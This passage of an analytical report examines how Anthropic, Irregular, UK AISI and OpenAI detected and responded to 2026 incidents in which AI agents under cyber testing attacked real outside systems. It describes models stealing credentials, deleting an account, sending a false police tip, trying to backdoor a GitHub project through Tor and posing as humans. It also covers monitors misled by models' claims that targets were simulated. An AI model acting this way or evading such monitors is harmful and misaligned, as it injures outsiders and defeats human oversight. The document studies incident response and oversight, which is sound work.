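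METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the investigation had an initial term of eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December. It published two other reports on Anthropic that autumn, both on different subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August document. A longer report in November covered the use of AI to speed up research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation of the intrusions. Most of what outsiders know about the intrusions therefore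 still comes from Anthropic.

### Why nobody was alerted

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic's prompts said there was no internet access, and the company believed this was true. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, but describes the access in these cases as unintentional. Neither company has published what it told the other about the setup. A monitor can flag a forbidden connection only if someone has specified which connections are forbidden and given it the network records to check.

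The models did not have to break out of anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction on this point. An alarm that detects sandbox escapes cannot go off when the sandbox already allows outside access.

Anthropic kept the transcripts but, as it explained in August, monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time. It generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It had put more work into monitoring its internal coding agents, and admits that this work left out evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

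Standard monitoring would have been little help. When Anthropic later ran the classifiers from its public products on the three incidents reported in July, the classifiers triggered on the test instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and would presumably have done the same in every harmless run. When applied only to the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run. Irregular makes the same complaint about existing tools and adds that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

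Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that a firm should have solved this problem before offering its services. Elze has a point, because the most useful signal was an unexpected outside connection, which can be detected without distinguishing permitted attacks from forbidden ones. In a closed environment, the only outside connection should be the one to the model, so any other is worth an alert, whatever the model is doing with it.

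Some of the models' own actions should also have triggered an alert to a human. In the January run, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. A failed stop command is easy to detect and has few innocent explanations. The internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped its attack, but no one read about this until July either.

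The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. One outside system, the public software repository Python Package Index (PyPI), automatically removed the harmful software within an hour. That was good containment, but PyPI had no way to alert the people running the test. The model carried on and was preparing a second piece of harmful software when its session timed out.

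Other AI companies used the same environment. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also reached the internet through it and broke into real systems. According to Irregular, models from several customers attacked the same website, whose name matched that of a fictional company in the test. Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. If any customer had noticed and told Irregular, that warning could have protected the website from the other customers' models.

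### What a random check would have found

Six affected runs in 141,006 is one in about 23,500, or 0.004%. If reviewers check a random share *s* of all runs, and *k* runs are affected, the chance that the sample includes at least one affected run is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

For a 1% sample and six affected runs, that is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%.

| Share of runs checked | Runs to read | Chance of including at least one of the six |
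|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 141 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1,410 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% |
| 40% | 56,402 | 95% |

Spotting the intrusion in one affected run would probably have been enough to uncover the others, since Anthropic stopped its evaluations as soon as it found suspicious transcripts and identified the rest within a day. But a reviewer could have opened an affected transcript and missed the intrusion. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely contains over 2,000 actions, with the intrusion near the end. If a reviewer had an even chance of spotting the intrusion in an affected transcript, reviewing a 1% sample would have uncovered the problem only 3% of the time.

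The figure of one in 23,500 is rough. Casar asked which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and did not get a full answer. If many of the runs took place in environments that really were closed, the rate in the open ones was higher. The fourth incident came from transcripts that the first search had missed, so adding a seventh run to the same total would not give a reliable rate either.

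Sampling works much better for common faults than for rare events. The models attacked outsiders in very few runs, but the internet connection was probably open in every run of the affected tests. If there were 1,000 such runs (an invented figure), a random 1% sample of all runs would have a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer of that sample would almost certainly have found the fault by checking whether the machine could reach the internet, but would almost certainly not have found an attack.

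### Live monitoring and later review

| Check | When someone learns of the problem | Cost | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection test before the run | Before the model starts | A short test of each environment | All intrusions through an open connection |
| Live monitor that blocks the action | At the first forbidden action | Reading everything immediately, and interrupting some harmless runs | Most of the harm |
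| Live monitor that only alerts | At the first forbidden action, but the run continues until someone responds | The same reading, and on-call staff | Slow harm, and later runs |
| Review afterwards | Days to months later | The same reading, without the hurry | Repeats, and further use of stolen credentials |

Reading every run live takes about as much work as reading them all later. At ten minutes a run, people would need 23,500 hours to read all 141,006, or about 13 working years, so either method needs a model to do most of the reading. Live monitoring is more disruptive because its mistakes interrupt runs, while a mistake in a later review wastes only the reviewer's time. If a live monitor wrongly stopped 1% of these runs, it would interrupt 1,410 harmless ones to catch six. That is tolerable for tests, since staff can run them again, but someone would also need to look at every false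 stop.

A live alert could have prevented more harm in some runs than in others. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and published the harmful software at about the 1,400th. If the actions were evenly spaced, the gap was at least seven hours, because every run lasted at least ten. Even responders as slow as OpenAI's on 19 July, who took five and a half hours, could have stopped it in time. In the Opus 4.7 run, only 25 actions separated the discovery of the real company from the start of the download of its users' email addresses, which is between 7 and 25 minutes if those actions were also evenly spaced. A page to a sleeping responder would probably have come too late, and only a monitor that blocks actions before they run could have reliably protected those users.

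Anthropic has since built such monitors for its own tests. When they detect an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, they block the action, end the task and alert a human. Anthropic reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after discovering the first three, so they have not yet been shown to work on anything new. It also asks outside evaluators to verify the network settings before every evaluation, which takes less effort and would probably have been enough here.

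Even a thorough later review can reach the wrong verdict. Anthropic ran part of its existing monitoring for internal use, which reads transcripts after the event, on the same three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the model's written reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. However, it caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm it was causing. It therefore seems sensible to judge each transcript both with and without the model's reasoning.

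Anthropic's investigators had made a similar mistake. In July they wrote that the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* pointed out the next day that this account relied on the models' own commentary, which Anthropic's earlier research had found unreliable. By September the company had agreed that it claimed too much. It found that the models had acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

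A late review still has some value. Four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company, so a review the day after the first might have prevented the other three if the runs were far enough apart. Reviews also give other organisations a reason to check their own evaluations, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

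### Telling the people affected

The company should tell the affected organisation first, because only that organisation's staff can revoke the stolen credentials, restore deleted records and check what else happened. It should also tell the operator of any service the model misused, as Anthropic did with PyPI, and the firm that built the test, so that the firm can warn its other customers. These notices are in addition to any that the law requires the company to send to regulators.

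Anthropic identified the three incidents on a Friday and notified those affected on the Monday. Those three days were short compared with the months before, but they were the part of the delay that Anthropic could control, and stolen credentials can be used over a weekend. A mistaken warning alarms people needlessly, and the company needs time to work out whose systems its model entered. But a first message can be short. It needs to give the time of the access, the accounts and credentials involved, and the name of someone who will answer questions, and it can say that the investigation is unfinished.

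The delay in notifying Irregular is harder to defend. Anthropic stopped its own evaluations on 23 July but says it notified Irregular on 27 July. If other customers ran the same test in those four days, their models could have attacked the same website. Neither company says whether this happened, and they may have been in touch informally before the notice. A developer that suspects the environment is open has enough reason to call the firm that runs it the same day.

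Early notices also need correcting. In July, Anthropic publicly reported copied credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In September, it added that Opus 4.7 had deleted a user account. Anthropic may have told the victim about the deletion privately in July, but a victim who knew only what was in the public report would not have known to restore anything.

The delays were longer for milder incidents. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the police heard from Anthropic only shortly before the case became public in October. They had already marked the tip as spam, so they spent no time on it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the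 US administration then told AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents and fix the causes.

Irregular has faced sharper criticism than Anthropic. Its account gives no dates and no total number of incidents, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The Record also wrote that Irregular had not said whether the affected outsiders knew, although Irregular says in its post that it had ensured they were notified. Without dates, outside readers cannot judge whether they were notified promptly. Irregular calls for companies to agree on clearer arrangements for sharing information with each other before an incident happens.

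One organisation had still not heard from Anthropic when the company published its account on 30 July. By 9 September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected, but it has not explained how it reached that organisation. When emails to a general address go unanswered, much as when a page goes unacknowledged, a company can try the organisation's hosting provider or domain registrar, which usually have working contact details for their customers, or the national computer emergency response team. The company should give one named person the job of trying until someone at the organisation replies.

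In the meantime, the company can limit the damage on its own side by restricting access to the copied data, keeping only what the investigation needs, and closing any outside account where the model stored stolen credentials. It should not go back into the victim's system to repair it, since that would be a second unauthorised entry.

Publishing before the last victim knew was risky, because someone might identify the organisation and try to exploit the same weakness. Anthropic reduced that risk by naming none of the organisations and withholding most of the transcripts. Waiting was also risky, since other AI companies might have been running tests in the same open environment. On balance, publishing was probably right, as long as the search for the last victim continued.

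## From alert to shutdown within an hour: the UK AI Security Institute, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government laboratory that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July 2026, the day after Anthropic notified the outside organisations it could reach, an alert led AISI staff to discover that agents in one of their tests were attacking outsiders. The staff ended every run within an hour, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since Saturday.

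### The test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent has to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a 4 August blog post accompanying a longer technical report, the institute ran the task 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, in the worst case by trying to get harmful code into a public software project. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and has found no resulting harm.

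No agent tried to break out of its sandbox. As in Anthropic's tests, the agents could already reach the internet, and AISI had not told them which uses of it were forbidden, as Gooding points out in *UK Cyber Test*.

### The hour after the alert

AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert after detecting data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that it had proposed a harmful change to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. Within one hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Elsewhere AISI counts the hour from "discovery", but the two times can't be far apart if the review began within minutes.

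By that afternoon AISI had also cut off its own staff's access to the models, according to the security company NeuralTrust. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* lists four of them: Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI attributes the 19 actions to only two of these, so cutting off the others was a precaution. This caused little disruption because only AISI's own researchers lost access.

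Over the following days, staff used automated scans and expert reading to review all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. They then checked older tests for similar behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages.

The first hour went quickly partly because the alert pointed to a particular test machine, so AISI's security team knew whom to ask. OpenAI's responders on 19 July had to find that out first. The people AISI's team asked had set up the evaluation and knew what the agents were supposed to attack, so they could see at once that a stranger's software project was not part of it. An ordinary on-call responder might have had to find out whether the project had been created for the test.

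AISI could also stop the activity without waiting for a supplier or a customer, because it ran the agents on its own virtual machines and managed its researchers' access to the models. The decision to stop was probably easy once someone had seen a real victim. It probably also helped that this happened on a Tuesday morning, when people are usually at work. AISI has not published who gave the order or whether that person had standing permission, but any approval must have come quickly, since everything was finished in an hour.

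### Three days before the alert

AISI dates the activity to between 25 and 28 July but gives no clock times. Detection took between 54 and 84 hours, depending on when the first action took place on Saturday and when the alert came on Tuesday morning.

| Measure | Starts | Ends | AISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First action against an outsider | Alert | 54 to 84 hours |
| Time to respond | Alert | All runs ended, machines isolated | At most 1 hour |
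| Time to clean up elsewhere | Alert | Agents' material removed from GitHub | At most 7 days |

Detection therefore took up at least 98% of the time the agents were active, much as it had when outsiders used Mythos Preview in April. Only the response was fast, although NeuralTrust concluded that "the detection and response were fast".

Response time is measured from the alert, so nothing an agent does beforehand affects it, and incidents that never set off an alert are missing from the statistics. AISI mentions one alert, about one run, and seems to have found the other nine affected runs only by reading the records afterwards. The response time would still have been one hour if there had been 50 other affected runs.

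Better detection can make a team's average response look worse. Suppose a team handles ten obvious incidents a year and contains each within an hour of the alert. It then buys a monitor that also catches ten subtle incidents a year that it used to miss, and these take five hours each to contain because they are harder to triage. The team's average response time rises from one hour to three, although it now catches twice as many incidents. Response times are therefore informative only alongside detection times, which investigators usually have to work out later from the logs. OpenAI gave both figures for an agent that reached the internet in September. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

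AISI accepts that its detection was too slow. Its monitoring covered the network in general and was not designed to follow an evaluation. Most of the agents' activity was ordinary web traffic to permitted sites. The agent in the worst case was detected because it used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and without Tor there might have been no alert. It also seems to have used Tor while opening false accounts, before it proposed the harmful code, so the alert may have come hours after its first Tor traffic.

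The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that AISI had planned a simpler control since April, limiting agents to a list of approved sites, but had put it off to build harder tests. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had once judged open access an acceptable risk, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

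Reading a few transcripts each day would probably also have worked. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected, a far higher share than in Anthropic's tests. A random sample of ten of those 43 would have had a 93% chance of including at least one affected run. The reading would have had to take place after the trouble started, and a model would have had to do the first pass, because the 122 runs averaged about 1,700 messages each. Even so, a check on Sunday evening might have saved more than a day.

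### The people who noticed first

The first person known to have acted against the agent was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas with no connection to AISI. According to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026), he noticed the harmful code while looking for software projects to contribute to, and posted a warning on the project's page. Two accounts run by the agent replied that he was wrong. Demir began to doubt himself, but he checked the code with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

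The student raised the alarm before the human maintainer made the decision that mattered, though AISI's blog post credits the maintainer with catching the code. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that shows the public warning came before the end of the agent's 34.5-hour run. The agent then had time to argue, alter its code and bring in a second account, so Demir very probably gave his warning before AISI's monitoring raised its alert.

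GitHub's own precautions also helped. The site holds back automatic checks on code from first-time contributors until someone approves them, and The Hacker News notes that the agent's change was waiting for this approval. The hold caused delay but did not stop the maintainer from accepting the change, and AISI concedes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. If Demir had found an internship, the maintainer might have faced two friendly accounts and no objection.

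### How a warning could reach an agent's operator

Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker. Even if he had suspected an AI agent, he could not have known that it belonged to a British government body. He learned this only when AISI contacted him afterwards.

During the tests, GitHub suspended an account that belonged to an agent in another run, and Gooding reports that the agent appealed while posing as a human. A suspension normally alerts an account's owner that something is wrong, but the agent was running this account. It dealt with the suspension itself, and no one at AISI is known to have noticed.

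The agents read both warnings and replied, so the warnings had reached AISI's computers. A monitor that scanned incoming text for accusations and suspension notices could have paged the evaluation team. No real person should be writing to an agent in a simulated network, so the monitor would raise few false alerts. Outsiders would only have to do what they already do, which is complain to whoever seems responsible. This seems the most promising remedy, though it works only for operators who keep their transcripts and monitor them live.

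When the operator isn't watching, GitHub could send the name of a suspicious account to on-call contacts at organisations that test agents, and each could search its transcripts for that name. An exact match would rarely be a coincidence. Deciding which accounts to ask about is harder, since a large site deals with many fraudulent ones and most probably have nothing to do with AI tests. It would make sense to limit the enquiries to accounts that behave like an agent, for example by replying at all hours.

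Operators could also make their agents identifiable. Search engines already publish the internet addresses that their web crawlers use, so that website owners know whom to contact. An AI laboratory could route all test traffic through addresses registered in its name, with an emergency contact. It would have to enforce this outside the agent's control, by blocking anonymity networks and any other route that avoids the registered addresses. Each blocked attempt could raise an alert. But websites may treat traffic from a known laboratory differently, which makes the test less realistic.

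None of this is standard practice yet. In May, more than 400 people took part in a workshop on AI incidents held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they discussed how to trace an agent's actions across systems and share information about incidents between organisations. They also warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that has access to other services. AISI had a similar problem, because isolating its machines did not remove the accounts and code its agents had left on GitHub.

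### Notifying others

AISI notified GitHub before publishing its account. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to inform the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted Demir, the maintainer, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, AISI also contacted the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

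AISI went public a week after the alert, which was quick for an investigation of this size, but it withheld the names of accounts and projects and the digital fingerprints of the harmful files. Withholding these details protects the people involved, but The Hacker News points out that outsiders can't identify the 145 code repositories where one agent placed harmful software. Anyone who downloaded something from those repositories before the clean-up has to rely on AISI or GitHub to contact them.

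### Restart, live monitoring and review

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC, and was resuming most of its testing. The pause lasted about nine weeks, compared with two days at OpenAI in early July. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

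Under the plan for live monitoring, a second model would review each action before the agent carried it out. AISI concedes that this is difficult in a hacking test, but false alarms could still be manageable. If a monitor had checked all 212,840 messages from the July runs and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would have raised about 213 false alerts in four days, or fewer than two per run. At one in 100, it would have raised more than 2,000.

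The monitor also needs to be sceptical of the agent's reasons. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that put the model into simulated copies of the original test. The model often decided, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models and warns that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that checks where a message is going is less exposed to this problem than one that relies on the agent's explanation. In the July investigation, AISI had only summaries of the models' reasoning, which is another reason for an outside tester to concentrate on actions.

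In October the British government widened the roles of AISI and the NCSC. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that they will work with a government department on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. A contact point for warnings from the public would fit well into that work, though the announcement gave few details.

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and that the two were still settling its scope. AISI's list of publications did not include such a review in late November. The two studies that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October focus on why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Everything known about the response, including the one-hour figure, still comes from AISI.

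## OpenAI's new rules: pause unless the alert is cleared

AISI's staff ended their tests within an hour of an alert, but AISI has not published any rule that required them to. OpenAI, whose on-call staff had let a run continue on 27 June, wrote such a rule in August. People who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default, but people still have to carry it out.

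### From the alert to the pause

The rule first appeared on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Eight days later, the company's technical report on the Hugging Face incident repeated it and added plans.

Monitors examine an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a detection. The most severe alerts, such as those about a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the responders may end the experiments involved. They have 30 minutes from the time they are paged to clear the alert.

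The most important change is that a run must now pause when responders are unsure about an alert. Under the new rule, the run of 27 June could have continued only if the on-call staff had conclusively shown that the alert was false. They could not have done so, because agents really were scanning the network. But a responder might reason that scanning is normal in a hacking test and close the alert as a false positive. To prevent this, "false" has to mean that the agents stayed within their permitted limits, and OpenAI has not published a definition of the term.

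OpenAI had already tried a pause by default on a smaller scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some employees use a model built for long tasks, withdrew it after it misbehaved in new ways, and restored it with an extra monitor. The monitor can pause a session and alert its user, who can resume the work if the monitor was wrong. A mistaken pause does very little harm when the user is at the keyboard. However, the user wants the work finished, and so has a reason to dismiss the alert without much thought. For the most severe alerts under the August rule, OpenAI pages safety and security staff as well as researchers, and they have less to gain from letting the run continue.

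### What was in force and what was planned

OpenAI described some of these rules as current practice and others as work in progress.

| Rule | Status in August 2026 | Known progress by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes | A goal | Monitors flagged a real case within 15 minutes in September |
| Page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts | In force | Still in use |
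| Let responders end experiments | In force | A central tool stops model output within 35 seconds |
| Pause unless responders clear the alert within 30 minutes | In force, but staff have to carry it out | No known change |
| End an evaluation if nobody answers the page | In development | Monitors can order a stop, but there is no known timer for unanswered pages |
| Severity triggers | In development | No known public list |
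| Responsible teams and decision rights | To be defined | No known public list |

The rule can work only where monitors are running, and none were running on the evaluations that led to the July intrusion. By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for success). For Astra, a stronger model then in development, it required monitoring of all tool use. By 18 November, according to its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. ExploitGym would now fall under these requirements.

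OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, or roughly one extra machine for every five running a model. The share varies widely between kinds of work, and a company under pressure to save computing power could be tempted to monitor less.

### Triggers, teams and decision rights

The planned framework will list behaviours that require escalation and the response to each level of severity. OpenAI gives three examples of possible triggers: attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another organisation's security controls. The message board would count as unauthorised coordination. The framework will cover reports by employees as well as automatic alerts. If it works as intended, a researcher who notices something odd, as a team did in late May, will no longer have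 to guess whether it matters or whom to tell.

For training runs, OpenAI has outlined three levels of response. The most serious misbehaviour leads to immediate containment, less serious misbehaviour to a correction during the run, and the least serious to a correction before the next run. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, researchers also track how often monitors flag a model during training, which helps them decide whether to continue or change the run. A slow rise in minor flags might be a good reason to stop, even if it never triggers a page.

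OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response. Each team will also need a named responder for every shift and a named substitute, because a page has to reach a person. The published rule does not cover disagreements between teams. If the researchers are sure that an alert is false and the security staff are not, then presumably nobody has conclusively cleared it and the activity should pause, but it would be better to write this down in advance.

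Decisions are still needed on who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Any on-call responder should be able to stop a run alone, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm and can be reversed. A restart should need approval from someone who has checked that the cause is gone. On 7 July, OpenAI approved a restart without knowing that agents in separate runs had been working together, and the agents were back on the internet within hours. The published pause rule sets a deadline for stopping but no condition for restarting.

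Triggers can also weaken over time, like the detection rules that Dhananjeyan and U traced. Each false page interrupts someone's sleep or research, so people will always have a reason to raise a threshold or exempt a noisy experiment. Nobody sees the incidents missed as a result until one does harm. Someone outside the research teams should therefore have to approve any change that makes a trigger less sensitive, and exemptions should expire automatically. The company can also replay the July transcripts after each change. If the monitors no longer raise a page, the trigger has become too weak. This test catches only known behaviour, but it takes little work, and researchers with a deadline can't easily dispute the result.

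A random check can reveal other gaps. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a layered system in which quick detectors screen a model's internal activity and send anything suspicious to a second model for review. The second model also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the detectors judged harmless. Random samples are much better at revealing common faults than rare ones.

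### When a pause is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *H* the harm that a pause would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of pausing. Pausing is worthwhile if

*pH* > *C*

or, equivalently, if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Only harm that the pause would prevent counts towards *H*, not damage that an agent has already done.

Suppose that pausing an evaluation costs $50,000 in idle machines and lost time, and that stopping a real escape avoids $10 million of harm. (These figures are invented.) Pausing is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. If the chance is 5%, the $50,000 pause avoids $500,000 of expected harm.

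This seems to suggest pausing immediately, without the 30 minutes. The reason to wait is that responders may be able to clear a false alert and save the cost of the pause. Let *W* be the harm that a real escape does during the wait, and *q* the share of false alerts that responders can clear in that time. If the alert is real, they have to pause either way, and waiting only adds *W*. If it is false, waiting saves *C* in a share *q* of cases. An immediate pause is therefore better if

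*pW* > (1 − *p*)*qC*

In the example, 5% of the harm, or $500,000, occurs in the first half hour, and responders clear 90% of false alerts in that time. The last column of the table assumes they never clear a real alert by mistake.

| Chance that the alert is real | Expected harm from waiting | Expected saving from waiting | Chance that it is real if still uncleared after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
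| 0.1% | $500 | $45,000 | 1% |
| 5% | $25,000 | $43,000 | 34% |
| 20% | $100,000 | $36,000 | 71% |

Waiting is better for the two less likely alerts, while pausing immediately is better for the 20% alert. The two choices are equally good at about 8%. The last column shows why it makes sense to pause at the end of the half hour if the alert hasn't been cleared. Responders can clear most false alerts, so one they haven't cleared is much more likely to be real than it was at the start. By then, even the 0.1% alert is likely enough to justify a pause.

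OpenAI's rule gives responders the same 30 minutes for every severe alert. They may pause the AI sooner, and probably should for the more convincing alerts. The company is working towards responses that vary with severity, which could include an immediate pause for types of alert that are usually right.

False pauses would hold up research. Suppose the monitors page the team 20 times a week, and 19 pages are false. With the figures above, responders would fail to clear about two of the 19 in time, and the resulting pauses would cost about $95,000 a week, or just under $5 million a year. That is half the harm of one real escape. If each pause interrupted a large training run and cost $5 million, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 50%, and pausing by default would be much harder to defend unless the possible harm were also larger.

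The best answer is to make pauses less disruptive. In a well-designed system, a paused run keeps its data and resumes where it left off, so a false alert leaves machines idle for only an hour or two. Checking alerts more thoroughly before paging anyone also helps. OpenAI's system does this with investigating agents, which can review an agent's whole history and reconstruct the sequence of events. Outsiders cannot tell how well this works in practice because, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the company has not published how often it stops jobs or how many of the stops followed false alerts.

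OpenAI has also paused training for much longer than half an hour. OpenAI says it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model in training got limited internet access on 20 September through a configuration error. It used the pause to repair the containment, not to decide whether the alert was real, so those 11 days should not count against the rule. If anything, the rule makes such repairs easier, because they can begin before the damage is done.

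### When nobody answers

The pause rule is useless if every responder misses the page. Suppose a team has two on-call responders who each miss 10% of pages. If they miss pages independently, both will miss the same page 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

This assumption fails when responders share holidays. Suppose that both responders are away and miss every page on 5% of days, about 18 a year, and that each independently misses one page in 19 on the remaining days. Each still misses 10% of pages over the year, but both now miss 5.3% of them, more than five times as many as before. Adding a third responder who takes the same holidays and is otherwise just as reliable lowers the share of pages that everyone misses only to 5.0%. Adding one in another country instead, who misses 10% of pages at unrelated times, lowers it to 0.5%. A fault in the paging service would still make all of them miss pages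 at the same time, including the responder abroad.

A company that looked only at each person's record would miss the problem. It has to measure how often nobody answers a page, preferably by sending unannounced test pages on weekends and holidays. The Tribune reports that the September escape happened on a Sunday and that a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it. This is encouraging, but one case can't show how often pages go unanswered.

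OpenAI wrote in August that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if responders did not react to an alert within "a short period of time", but it did not say how long that was. The table uses an assumed limit of ten minutes, plus the 35 seconds that OpenAI's shutdown tool now takes.

| Situation after a severe page | Longest time until the run stops |
|---|---|
| A responder investigates and follows the 30-minute rule | 30 min 35 s |
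| Nobody answers, and there is no automatic termination | No limit |
| Nobody answers, and the run ends automatically | 10 min 35 s |
| A responder acknowledges the page and then does nothing | No limit |

Without the timer, an alert on the first evening of a holiday could wait for days. The timer sets an upper limit however many people are away and even if the paging service fails, as long as it starts when the monitor raises the alert, not when a phone receives it.

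The last row of the table shows a gap in the plan as OpenAI has described it. Someone may acknowledge a page half asleep, or acknowledge it and then get stuck in the investigation. If an acknowledgement cancels the timer, the run will stop only if the responder remembers the rule and pauses it. Making the 30-minute deadline automatic as well would close this gap. An acknowledgement would then extend the timer to 30 minutes, and the run would pause unless a responder recorded a reason for clearing the alert.

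An automatic pause would also be better than termination for unanswered pages, wherever the work can resume. In the example of 20 pages a week, two responders with shared holidays would leave about one page a week unanswered on average, and it would usually be a false alarm. Permanently ending runs because both responders were unavailable would soon make the system unpopular.

OpenAI seems to have added automatic stops alongside the timer. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model runs alongside the training of every frontier model and can trigger a stop itself. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* also reports that the system can halt affected work automatically in critical cases. It is unclear which alerts trigger an automatic stop. In September, the run was still going when a person began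 to review the alert, so the alert had not triggered an automatic stop by then.

Engineers are often reluctant to let software act on its own in production, the live systems that people depend on. A mistaken automatic action can cause an outage that the person on call has to fix. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 860 Microsoft developers about where they wanted help from AI. The developers wanted explicit limits on what an AI system may do by itself, and they wanted it to have no more access than it needs. This is only indirect evidence, since they were discussing tools for their own work rather than emergency stops, but a monitor that halts a colleague's experiment is a similar case.

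A monitor that can only stop a run fits these wishes fairly well. It needs no permission to delete data, change code or cancel accounts, and a person can undo its decision. OpenAI has also started with its research systems, where a mistaken stop delays an experiment rather than cutting off customers. In a hospital or a bank, it might be better to automatically remove an agent's access to one dangerous tool and leave the rest of the service running.

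### If the shutdown tool fails

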